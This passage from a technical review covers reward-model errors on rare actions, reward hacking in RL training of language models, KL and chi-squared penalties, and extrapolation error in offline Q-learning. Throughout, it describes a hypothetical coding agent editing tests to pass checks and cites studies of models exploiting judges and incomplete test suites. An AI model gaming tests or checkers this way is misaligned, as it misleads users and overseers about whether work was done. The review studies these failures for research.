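They also prove a bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted fit's loss on the current policy exceeds the best achievable loss by at most

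4W·ℜ + W·C·√((2/N) ln(2/δ))

where W is the largest possible weight, N is the number of labelled pairs, C is the largest possible loss on one pair, and ℜ measures how easily the reward model can fit random labels. Both terms grow in proportion to W. Keeping the second term constant takes W² times as many labels.

Suppose training raises the coding agent's probability of asking from 0.01 to 0.5, mostly by making repairs less likely. W is then about 25 for a pair with a question and a repair, and 2,500 for a pair with two questions. Only about one of the 10,000 labelled pairs contains two questions, yet such pairs should carry a quarter of the total weight. The expected effective sample size is about 16 pairs, compared with about 400 runs for the same change of policy when each log contained a single run. It is smaller for pairs because each pair's weight is the product of two ratios.

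Reweighting needs labelled examples of what the new policy does, and these are scarce because the old policy rarely did it. It can't add examples of a behaviour that no labelled pair contains, such as asking a question.

To control the variance, Ackermann and colleagues flatten the weights by raising them to a power η, which they set to 0.001 in all their language model experiments. A weight of 2,500 becomes 1.008, and even e¹⁰⁰ becomes only 1.11, so the estimate is stable but most of the shift is left uncorrected. They liken this setting to using the geometric mean of the token ratios, but for the 106-token responses in their chat experiments, that would be a power of about 0.01. They also mix some of the new policy's probability into the denominator, which made little difference.

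### Results on summarisation and chat

Ackermann and colleagues retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. They treated a separate reward model as the true standard, using it both to label the original pairs and to evaluate the final policies. The table shows how often this separate model scored the policy's response higher than a reference response.

| Task and policy | Standard training | One correction | Two corrections |
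|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summarisation, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summarisation, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summarisation, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains are large on summarisation and small on chat. Only the first row is an average over several random seeds. In a separate check on Pythia 1B, with GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

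The evidence that the weights caused the gains is weaker. The method also changes the KL penalty, which after each correction keeps the policy close to its most recent version instead of the original one. In a single-seed comparison on Pythia 1B, standard training reached 59.6%, and changing only the KL reference raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one correction and 71.7% with two. So about eight of the twelve points gained required no correction to the reward model. The results also didn't rise or fall steadily with the flattening power. Powers of 0.001 and 0.01 both gave about 74%, while 0.003 gave 70%. The ablations don't include retraining with every weight set to 1, which would have isolated the effect of weighting.

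A toy experiment supports the theory more directly. The action was a point in a square, the reward model was a network with four hidden units, and the weights were not flattened. The original reward model became inaccurate as the policy moved, and repeatedly correcting it brought the policy close to the best possible result. But the starting policy spread its actions widely, so the data already covered the areas the policy later moved into.

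In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) avoid old data by updating part of the reward model on the current policy's responses, and they also feed it the policy's hidden states. Their method raised win rates on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points over the same training algorithm with an ordinary reward model. It needs no new labels because it treats the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each group as the preferred and rejected ones. These updates can reinforce the error if the reward model overrates test edits.

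### Whose responses to label

Developers can also collect responses from a stronger model, which could supply good responses that the policy would almost never write. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on medical questions in *Chasing the Tail*. For each of 5,000 prompts, they sampled a pair of responses either from the policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, or from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They trained reward models on the pairs, which GPT-4.1 labelled, and then used those reward models to train the policy. The win rates are against Qwen3-8B, with GPT-4.1 as judge. HealthBench scores medical answers against criteria written by experts.

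| Responses used to train the reward model | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own | 26.8% | 0.3036 |
| Gemini's | 22.4% | 0.2798 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.3032 |

The set with better responses was worse for training the reward model. Combining the two sets raised the win rate but not the HealthBench score. The researchers interpret this as the reward model learning superficial features that appeal to the judge. The combined set was also twice as large, so its higher win rate may partly come from the extra labels.

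Both responses in each pair came from the same model, so no label compared a Gemini response with one of the policy's own. As in the example of poems and code, the data did little to determine how the two groups rank against each other. This may be one reason Gemini's responses helped so little. That finding may not hold at larger scale. *Chasing the Tail* notes that other developers have trained good reward models on other models' responses, using up to 20 million samples.

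In the same study, strong responses were more useful for writing explicit criteria. GPT-4.1 compared strong responses from several models and used the differences to refine a checklist for each prompt, with items such as whether the answer recommends urgent imaging. Training on the weighted share of criteria met gave a win rate of 34.4% and a HealthBench score of 0.3513. These criteria apply in the same way whichever model wrote the response.

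### A judge tested on a changing policy

Most tests of reward models use a fixed set of responses. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) instead measured a judge's calibration on a policy's own answers while the policy was training. When a calibrated judge gives answers a 0.8 probability of being correct, about 80% of them are correct. To compute calibration error, they sorted answers into ten bins by predicted probability and averaged the gap between prediction and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

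Their judge is a 26-billion-parameter language model with an added component trained to answer multiple-choice questions with probabilities. Given a solution but not the reference answer, it outputs the probability that the final answer is correct. They averaged its probabilities over both orders of the options and adjusted them with two parameters. They fitted these parameters on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then froze them.

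The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, produced 25,600 mathematics answers over 100 training steps, and the judge's calibration error on them was 0.074. In a separate run, a judge that used the same underlying model's ordinary next-token probabilities had an error of 0.141. Training with the first judge raised the policy's accuracy on MATH500 from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as training with the answer key (76.9%). Training with the second judge raised it to 75.5%, but the difference between the two judges is small enough to be noise.

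So a frozen judge can stay fairly well calibrated as the policy changes, at least over a short run. Calibration was worse when training used only problems that the starting policy mostly failed. In that case, the judge gave answers an average 0.28 probability of being correct, but only 17% were correct. This fits Pan and colleagues' observation that reward models for reasoning steps often struggle on difficult questions because they are trained on easier ones.

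The experiment used one random seed, one small policy and only mathematics, and 100 steps may be too few for training to expose the judge's weaknesses. It also can't show how the judge handles rare kinds of answers, because the calibration error weights each kind by how often the policy produces it. A kind that makes up one answer in a thousand would contribute about 26 of the 25,600 answers. Even if the judge were completely wrong about all 26, the overall error would change by at most 0.002.

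### What ranking accuracy leaves out

Developers usually report a reward model's ranking accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. This measure also changes little when the model misjudges rare responses. If the test pairs came from the coding agent, always preferring a test edit to a repair would lower the reward model's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Getting every comparison between a question and a repair wrong would lower it by about 2 points. Benchmarks can include more unusual responses, but only of the kinds their designers thought of.

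Accuracy can also vary within the subject a benchmark covers, depending on which model wrote the responses. *Chasing the Tail* tested its initial checklists on pairs of responses from a weaker model and pairs from a stronger one. The checklists agreed with GPT-4.1's preference on 66.2% of the weaker model's pairs but only 40.3% of the stronger model's, counting ties as errors. As training improves a policy, its responses become more like the stronger model's, so the lower figure becomes more relevant.

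High accuracy on preference benchmarks doesn't guarantee good judgements of correctness. Agnihotri and Kapoor compared their judge with Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs, after calibrating both on 100 labels. Skywork was more accurate on two preference benchmarks (95.1% against 89.1%, and 89.4% against 85.2%) but less accurate at deciding whether a single answer was right (66.8% against 73.5%). Before calibration, Skywork's scores, converted directly into probabilities, averaged 0.90 on answers of which only 47% were correct, which is unsurprising because the model was trained only on differences between scores.

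The same Skywork model ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2. Yet in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that it gave random text low scores but scored gibberish produced by optimisation above answers written by GPT-5. Random text is therefore a poor test of how a reward model scores the unfamiliar text that training might find.

### Programs that check answers

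A program that checks answers doesn't extrapolate from labelled examples, so a shift in the policy doesn't by itself make it less accurate. A judge that only reads code lacks this advantage. When Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge gave a coding answer a probability above 0.9 of being correct, the answer was correct only 74% of the time. They suggest that the judge can't detect failures that would appear when the code runs.

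But the program gives no credit for work it doesn't check. On 823 of the 5,584 mathematics problems in that study, the starting policy got all eight attempts wrong. The answer key provides no training signal on such a problem, even if one attempt went wrong only in the last line. A judge can give partial credit, but adding that credit to the answer key on hard problems gave 75.7% on MATH500, against 75.3% for the answer key alone, a difference within the noise.

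Running the tests would catch many of the coding agent's faulty repairs that a reward model might overrate, but test results would still give the wrong score when the agent asks a question or edits the tests. A reward model could learn to score both actions correctly, but only if its labeled data included enough examples of them, and the agent rarely does either.

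## When a wrong score on a rare action becomes reward hacking

A wrong score on an action does no damage while the agent almost never takes that action. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes reward hacking as a shift of probability towards outputs that raise the proxy reward (the score that training optimises) and lower the true reward. By that definition, the checker's mistake about test edits becomes reward hacking only if training makes test edits more common. That increase can take a very long time in an idealised model of training, but common training methods can make it much faster.

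### Why a rare error can be harmless

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out which outputs gain probability under policy gradient. In their model, a list of numbers φ(y) describes the features of each output y, which is a whole response. The logit of y is the dot product of φ(y) with the trainable parameters. Training follows the exact gradient of the expected proxy reward in infinitely small steps, and the logit of y changes at the rate

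π(y) A(y) ‖φ(y)‖² + Σ_{z≠y} π(z) A(z) φ(z)·φ(y)

where A is the advantage in proxy reward. As in the earlier policy-gradient rule, the push that y gets from its own score (the term before the sum) is scaled by its own probability. The sum adds the push from other outputs with similar features.

Their Proposition 2 turns this into a guarantee. Suppose the proxy and true rewards differ only on a set Z of outputs, by at most Δ, and that one policy trains on each reward from the same starting policy π₀. If

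π₀(Z) ≤ 2ε / (Δ exp(10B²T))

where B is the length of the longest feature list, then the two policies stay within a total-variation distance of ε until time T. Time here is roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates.

The tolerated starting probability shrinks exponentially with T because the bound has to cover the worst case of two kinds of compounding growth. The probability of a rare set of outputs can grow in proportion to its current value, and a small gap between two training runs can widen in proportion to its current size. With B = 1, Δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the tolerated starting probability is 0.02 at T = 0, 0.001 at T = 0.3, and less than one in a million at T = 1.

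In the worst case, a wrong score on a rare action can be harmless for many updates and then quickly lead to reward hacking. Suppose the coding agent doesn't have the option of asking, so it repairs with probability 0.999 (average reward 0.7) and edits the test with probability 0.001 (reward 1). Assume also that the two options share no features. We calculate that exact training with a learning rate of 1 would need about 1,500 updates to raise the probability of test editing from 0.1% to 1%, but only about 180 more to raise it to 50%.

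Shang and colleagues list three simplifications in their model, all of which matter for rare actions: it uses a linear softmax policy instead of a neural network, exact gradients instead of samples, and a single prompt.

### Benign, harmful and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues call an error benign if it hardly affects training. Errors on improbable outputs are one kind. Another is a wrong score below the policy's starting average, because an output with such a score usually wouldn't gain probability anyway. They make an exception for outputs with the highest true reward, such as the coding agent's question. The checker gives the question 0, well below the average of 0.69, so training makes the agent's best option even rarer. This error isn't reward hacking, because it doesn't make any bad output more likely, but it still leaves the user worse off.

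A reward error is harmful when it gives a bad output the highest proxy reward. Less obviously, it can also be harmful when it gives a middling score to a bad output that the policy already produces often. Training pushes each output y by π(y)A(y), its probability times its advantage, so a common output with a small advantage can gain faster than a rare output with a large one. The policy then concentrates on the common output, and training can stall there.

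For the same reason, a scoring error can help training. If a mediocre output is common and the best output is rare, scoring the mediocre one too low keeps training from stalling on it. Shang and colleagues prove that this can save an arbitrarily long time if the best output starts out rare enough.

They tested the idea by training Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two formatting constraints. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the model could end up learning only that one with partial credit, but both with the all-or-nothing reward. They also found cases where partial credit worked quickly and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

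Their work on evaluating reward models gives indirect evidence about rare outputs. They trained four language models against 13 reward models each and checked how well ranking accuracy predicted the gain in true reward (simulated by another reward model). Ignoring errors that were probably harmless because the responses scored low usually improved the prediction. Giving less weight to improbable responses did not consistently help, so errors on those responses were probably not the main reason accuracy predicted poorly. Even the better measures had correlations below 0.4.

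### How sampling and normalisation change the push

Real training estimates the gradient from samples. A group of 16 responses has a 1 − 0.999¹⁶ = 1.6% chance of including a test edit, so most groups give no information about test editing. A batch of 256 such groups would contain about four test edits. Sampling alone doesn't change the gradient's average effect on test editing, but it concentrates that effect in occasional large contributions.

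GRPO makes those doses larger, because its usual form divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The derivation and the table below are our own calculations. Suppose one of G responses earns 1 and the others earn 0. The mean reward is 1/G and the standard deviation is √(G−1)/G, so the successful response gets an advantage of

(1 − 1/G) / (√(G−1)/G) = √(G−1)

In a group of 16, the advantage is 3.9 with the division and 0.94 without it. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds, in a similar comparison, that the division raises the advantage nearly threefold in groups of 8 and up to about tenfold in groups of 64 to 128.

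Let p be the probability that a response succeeds. In a very large group, each success has an advantage of (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)), the formula *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gives for GRPO. Successes make up a fraction p of the samples, so they contribute √(p(1 − p)) to the average push, or about √p when p is small. Without dividing by √(p(1 − p)), they would contribute about p.

Groups in practice are not that large. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the push from a group equals the standard deviation of its rewards, which is zero if every response fails. When the group size G times the success probability p is far below 1, most groups contain no success, and the average push is about p√(G−1).

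| Probability of success | No division, groups of 16 | Division, groups of 16 | Division, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.084 | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| 0.01 | 0.0093 | 0.037 | 0.099 |
| 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.0039 | 0.032 |

At a probability of 0.001, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the push by about 4 in groups of 16 and by about 30 in very large groups. The push still shrinks as the action becomes rarer, but the square root in the standard deviation makes it shrink much more slowly.

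These figures assume that no other kind of response succeeds. On tasks where 70% of repairs pass, a test edit gets an advantage of only about 0.65. On a task the agent can't solve, a lone test edit in a group of 16 gets 3.9, so training reinforces test editing most strongly on the hardest tasks.

A neural network also shares parameters across prompts and responses, so training on other responses can make a hack more likely. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a condition for this. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients of the log-probability of correct responses, hacks (wrong responses that the checker accepts) and rejected responses. If q is the share of hacks among accepted responses, that share grows exactly when

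(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The term with q is never negative, but it is usually small while hacks are rare, so early growth depends mainly on the other term, which Moya and colleagues call leakage. Leakage is positive when a change that favours correct responses over rejected ones favours hacks even more. For example, practice at making tests pass might also make the coding agent more likely to change the tests. The result assumes exact gradients but doesn't require a linear policy or a single prompt.

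### Why a KL penalty can fail

A KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy close enough to its starting point for the reward to stay accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that it can fail completely if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. They write the proxy reward U as the true utility V plus an error X. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential:

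e^(tx) P(X > x) → ∞ for every t > 0

If U is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, then for any target, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches the target and stays within the limit.

Moving a probability of c/t onto responses with rewards above t produces such a policy. This adds at least about c to the average reward. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) ln(1/P(U > t)). With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases. If c = 10 and P(U > t) = 1/t³, the divergence is 0.15 nats at t = 1,000 and 0.0003 at t = 1,000,000. With a light tail of e^(−t), it would be about 10 nats in both cases.

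The resulting policy behaves almost exactly like the starting policy, except that it very rarely gives a response with an enormous score. If true utility is light-tailed, the policy is hardly more useful than before, however high its proxy reward. The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The theorem shows that these policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that reward and KL divergence would more likely both grow under an ordinary penalty. They also prove that if the error and the utility are light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true utility without limit.

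To see which case applies in practice, they tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores on 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, as did the Pythia model's scores on random text, which suggests light tails. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. Producing the best one 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

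These tests can't rule out heavy tails, because 16,000 samples provide little information about one-in-a-million events, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible text. Even light tails aren't enough for safety. Earlier work had found that optimising a reward model eventually lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this happens because large errors tend to occur where utility is low, which violates the assumption that error and utility are independent.

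A checker that returns only 0 or 1 can't have heavy-tailed errors, but a KL penalty can still fail to prevent reward hacking. Suppose a hack with a starting probability of one in a million earns 1 and everything else earns 0. With a penalty strength of 0.05, as in the earlier reward-model example, the ideal policy would give the hack about 99.8% of the probability.

### Correlated proxies and the chi-squared penalty

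KL divergence charges little for rare actions because it depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio. Chi-squared divergence depends on the ratio itself:

χ²(π′‖π) = Σ π′(a)²/π(a) − 1

Raising an event's probability from one in a million to 1% produces a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats, which is 0.01 × ln(10,000) minus a small contribution from the other events. The chi-squared divergence is about 0.01²/0.000001, or 100. The next table compares this change with two changes to the coding agent.

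| Change in probability | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| One-in-a-million event, to 1% | 0.08 | 100 |
| Test edit, from 0.1% to 50% | 2.76 | 249 |
| Question, from 1% to 50% | 1.61 | 24 |

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this difference in a method for preventing reward hacking. They define a reasonable proxy as one whose correlation r with the true reward is positive over the situations and actions that a base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

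The definition allows the proxy to be completely wrong about rare actions. By our calculation, the correlation between the checker's reward and the user's outcome is 0.98 over the coding agent's runs, even though the checker is wrong about both questions and test edits. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a milder example with three responses. Two are common, and the proxy ranks them correctly. The third has a probability of 2% and the lowest true quality but the highest proxy reward, so strong optimisation selects it.

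Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the change in true reward. Let G be the policy's gain in true reward over the base policy and G̃ its gain in proxy reward, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Then

G ≥ (1/r) (G̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²))

where χ² measures how far the policy has moved from the base policy. The bound applies only if the new policy avoids everything that the base policy never does. It leads to a penalty of λ√χ², with λ equal to the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). For the coding agent, λ would be about 0.1. Switching entirely to test edits would then raise the proxy reward by 0.31 and incur a penalty of about 3.1, so it wouldn't pay.

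The divergence in the bound compares how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. Laidlaw and colleagues call this frequency the occupancy measure. For a chatbot that writes a single response, comparing occupancy measures is equivalent to comparing the responses. For an agent that takes many steps, small changes in its choices can accumulate and lead to very different situations. In their simulation of insulin treatment, a policy gave only slightly less insulin at each step, but patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

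The penalties were tested in five environments. The table shows the median true reward (higher is better) over five runs at the best penalty strength.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin treatment (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
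| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Policies optimised without a penalty did worse than the base policy in every environment. A chi-squared penalty on occupancy beat a KL penalty on actions in every environment, but by only 0.13 for the language model, where the KL runs varied by 0.27. Choosing the best penalty strength also required the true reward, which a developer normally doesn't have.

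Related theory also supports stronger penalties on rare events. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that limiting a Rényi divergence of order above 1, instead of KL, prevents unbounded reward inflation for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is ln(1 + χ²).

A chi-squared penalty, like a KL penalty, applies to good rare actions as well as bad ones, but it is much stronger. Raising the rate at which the agent asks questions to 50% produces a chi-squared divergence 15 times as large as the KL divergence, so the penalty would discourage this valuable change even if the developer corrected the reward for asking.

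### Measured cases

Detecting reward hacking requires information about correctness that doesn't come from the training reward. Moya and colleagues prove that a record of prompts, responses and checker verdicts looks the same whether the accepted responses are right or wrong. Researchers therefore score the same responses with a "gold" standard that training doesn't use.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o mini scoring the answers against written criteria. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on a different set of medical questions, using both this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. In a similar experiment on science questions, the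 stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

The stronger judge can also be wrong. Errors that change with the policy could make one score fall as the other rises, though a constant bias couldn't. Yang and colleagues found other signs of hacking, including answers that had become more template-like. Scoring a random subset of the criteria at each step reduced the decline on science questions but didn't stop it. Yang and colleagues don't report how common the template-like answers were at the start, so this case shows reward hacking but not that it began with a rare action.

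A coding experiment is closer to the test-editing example and used a more reliable gold standard. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model on programming problems with an incomplete test suite. The model could exploit the suite, for example by returning an object that counted as equal to anything. The pass rate on these tests rose to 0.86, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. Most solutions were honest early in training, but the share of hacks rose towards about 0.65 over the last 60 steps.

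*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) gives the clearest record of a behaviour going from unseen to nearly universal. In one run, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to write database queries, with a larger model's judgement of each query's correctness as the reward. None of its first 400 training responses wrapped the query in explanatory prose, but 391 of the last 400 did. The program that tested the final model rejected this format, so the model's measured accuracy was 0%.

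The judge failed to penalise a format that the test program couldn't read, but this wasn't quite reward hacking, because the average judged reward fell slightly during the change. The run was also an outlier. Still, it shows how little an early sample can rule out. None of the 400 responses sampled used the format, but its initial rate could have been as high as about 0.7%, at 95% confidence.

### How long rarity protects

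The theory of benign errors is compatible with the measured cases if rarity mainly delays reward hacking rather than preventing it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) test this most directly in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems and used other language models to judge its answers. Some judges accepted worthless answers such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:".

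The untrained model almost never wrote such answers. Only 19 of its 174,760 responses matched any of the 14 patterns studied. In three control runs where Lyu and colleagues did not change this rate, no pattern became much more frequent within 300 steps, even with the judge that was easiest to fool. To study higher rates, they first taught the model the patterns with examples, each pattern appearing in 0.3% to 4% of them.

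They then multiplied each pattern's starting frequency by the share of problems on which the judge accepted it. The result, which they call exposure, is the expected number of rewarded responses per step. A pattern took off in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first to take off was always the one with the highest exposure. That pattern was also the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of the 12 runs. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the time to onset.

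Each pattern had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before it took off. At the same batch size of 256, a test edit with a probability of 0.001 would earn about one reward every four steps. If that rate stayed constant, it would need at least 900 steps to collect 234 rewards, so a 300-step experiment would make the loophole look harmless. (The threshold may be different with another batch size or learning rate.)

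Patterns became common only on hard problems, as the calculation for lone successes suggests. But this result doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, because a success on a hard problem is further above the group's average even without the division.

Patterns with low starting exposure could also take over later. In three of four runs with two competing patterns, one pattern spread first, but by step 300 another that the judge accepted more often had replaced it. The replacements had starting exposures of only 0.89 to 1.46. Once the first pattern made up most of each group, its reward was close to the group average, so only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate could still spread.

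How long the delay lasts depends on more than the starting rate. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding problems with loopholes, such as letting the model write its own test function. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses were hacks. Policies that hacked more at the start sometimes took longer to reach onset, and repeated runs of the same recipe varied. These findings are compatible with those of Lyu and colleagues, who kept the training recipe fixed and predicted which pattern would take off first.

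Sampling more responses per prompt could make reward hacking start earlier, probably because rare hacks turned up sooner in training. Hacks also spread between prompts. In one environment, the prompt showed a few example tests, and many responses passed those tests with incorrect code. Responses that hard-coded the expected answers were much rarer at first, but they eventually dominated.

The order of the training problems also affected when reward hacking began. Deng and colleagues used a simulator fitted to earlier runs to choose four orderings. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these than with four standard orderings. Starting with easy problems, a common choice, led to earlier hacking than many alternatives. They suggest that an easy-first ordering leaves the hard problems until late in training, when correct answers are too rare to compete with a hack the model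 has already found.

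## How critics value actions absent from their data

In the cases of reward hacking above, a bad action spread only after the policy had taken it and the evaluator had rewarded it. But a critic that learns from its own predictions, as critics do in much of classical reinforcement learning, can push training towards an action that nobody has taken. The critics used for language models mostly avoid this failure, but only because they don't score untaken tokens.

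### The Bellman backup

A critic could learn Q(s,a) by waiting for each run to end and averaging the total rewards. Temporal-difference learning doesn't wait. It combines the reward from one step with the critic's own prediction of what follows. If the agent took action a in situation s, earned reward r and reached situation s′, the target for Q(s,a) is

r + γ Q(s′,a′)

Here a′ is the next action, and the discount γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Moving Q(s,a) towards this target is called a Bellman backup. Using the critic's own prediction in the target is called bootstrapping.

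Methods differ in how they choose a′. SARSA uses the action that the agent really took next, so the data contain it. Q-learning uses the action with the highest predicted value:

r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′)

The log supplies s, a, r and s′, but Q-learning picks a′ itself, and it may pick an action that no log contains.

Suppose the company has corrected its rewards and trains a Q-learning critic on the coding agent's logs. The logs contain thousands of cases in which the agent opens the failing test just before it faces its three options. The critic values repairing at 0.70 and asking at 0.88, both close to the truth. No log contains a test edit, but the network happens to value that action at 0.95. With γ = 1 and no immediate reward, the target for opening the test is the highest of the three values, 0.95, although the true value of opening it is at most 0.90. The error for an action that never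 occurs in the logs has therefore spread to a very common one. More logs of the same kind wouldn't correct it, because they would produce the same target.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call a critic's errors in valuing actions absent from its data extrapolation error. They first show that if the critic is a table with a separate entry for every situation and action, Q-learning on fixed data converges to the right values for an imaginary environment. In that environment, every missing action ends the run and gives a reward equal to its entry's initial value. In a neural network, the value of a missing action depends instead on what the network has learned about other actions.

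The error also spreads to earlier steps. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) shows that the error in Q(s,a) includes γ times the average error at the next step. With γ = 0.99, an error in a situation the agent is certain to reach still has about 90% of its size ten steps earlier.

### Why the maximum selects errors

When the target takes a maximum over actions, the critic's overestimates and underestimates don't cancel, as they partly would in an average. Suppose ten actions are equally good, and the critic's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest of the ten is too high by about 1.54s on average. This error, called maximisation bias, is about 0.56s for two actions, 2.5s for a hundred, and 4.4s for a vocabulary of 128,000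 tokens.

Repeated backups compound it. If the estimates are already too high by b on average, the next backup makes them too high by

γ(b + 1.54s)

The bias starts at zero and approaches γ × 1.54s/(1 − γ). When γ = 0.99, that limit is about 150s, and the bias reaches 97s after a hundred backups.

This calculation assumes that every situation offers ten equally good actions that all lead to the same next situation, that each backup adds fresh independent errors of the same size, and that no new data correct them. The bias is often smaller in practice. If the network overrates all ten actions by the same amount, taking the maximum adds no further bias. If one action is better than the others by much more than s, that action usually has the highest estimate and the bias nearly disappears.

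With near-deterministic data, the critic estimates the common action's value accurately and the others' poorly. Even a perfect estimate for the common action hardly helps. If all ten actions are equally good and the nine rare ones have errors of size s, the expected maximum estimate is still about 1.49s too high, and a rare action has the highest estimate 511 times out of 512. The common action reliably has the highest estimate only if the rare actions are clearly worse. If each is worse by 3s, one of them still has the highest estimate about 1.2% of the time.

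### Agents that learn from another agent's data

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much damage this does in practice with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Its actions are continuous forces, so the critic can't check every action for the maximum. Their algorithm, DDPG, instead trains a policy network to output actions that the critic rates highly, and uses that network's choice as a′. They trained agents on three sets of data, without letting them try anything themselves:

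- The "final buffer" held everything an earlier agent had experienced over a million steps, with a lot of random noise added to its actions.
- In the "concurrent" test, two agents trained at the same time on identical data, but only one of them controlled the robot.
- The "imitation" data came from a million steps by an agent that had already finished training.

In all three tests, the agent that learned passively did much worse than the agent that produced the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The imitation test is the closest to the case of a near-deterministic policy. The data in that test contained almost only good actions, so the critic had little evidence of how much bad actions reduce the return. The learner soon preferred actions that the expert didn't take.

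The final-buffer agent's failure shows that fairly varied data may not be enough either. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found a similar problem on Atari games with data from a single policy. The algorithms it tested did worse than both that policy and an ordinary agent that collected its own data.

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) paired agents on 57 Atari games to investigate why passive learning fails. Both agents in a pair used Double DQN, a form of Q-learning with neural networks, and trained on the same batches in the same order, but only the active agent chose what to do. The passive agent usually failed to learn to play well. The two networks gave similar values to the actions the active agent typically took, but after 100 million steps their highest-valued actions differed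 in more than 75% of situations on average. In about 12 games, the passive network also strongly overestimated some values.

When Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive agent the active agent's targets, the overestimation disappeared but most of the performance gap remained, so bootstrapping was not the root cause. In a stricter test, they copied a trained agent so that both networks started out identical, then froze the original and trained the copy on data from the original's play. In all but the easiest games, the copy's performance quickly collapsed.

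The collapse also happened when the copy learned by regression on the total rewards that followed each action, with no bootstrapping and no maximum in the target. The copy predicted those rewards well for the actions in the data, but its values for atypical actions were badly wrong, and playing the highest-valued action was enough to ruin its performance. A network can therefore make extrapolation errors without Bellman backups, although backups can amplify them.

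Other variations point to missing actions as the cause:

| Change to the experiment | Effect on the passive agent |
|---|---|
| Active agent takes more random actions | Does better relative to the active agent |
| Active agent takes fewer random actions | Does worse relative to the active agent |
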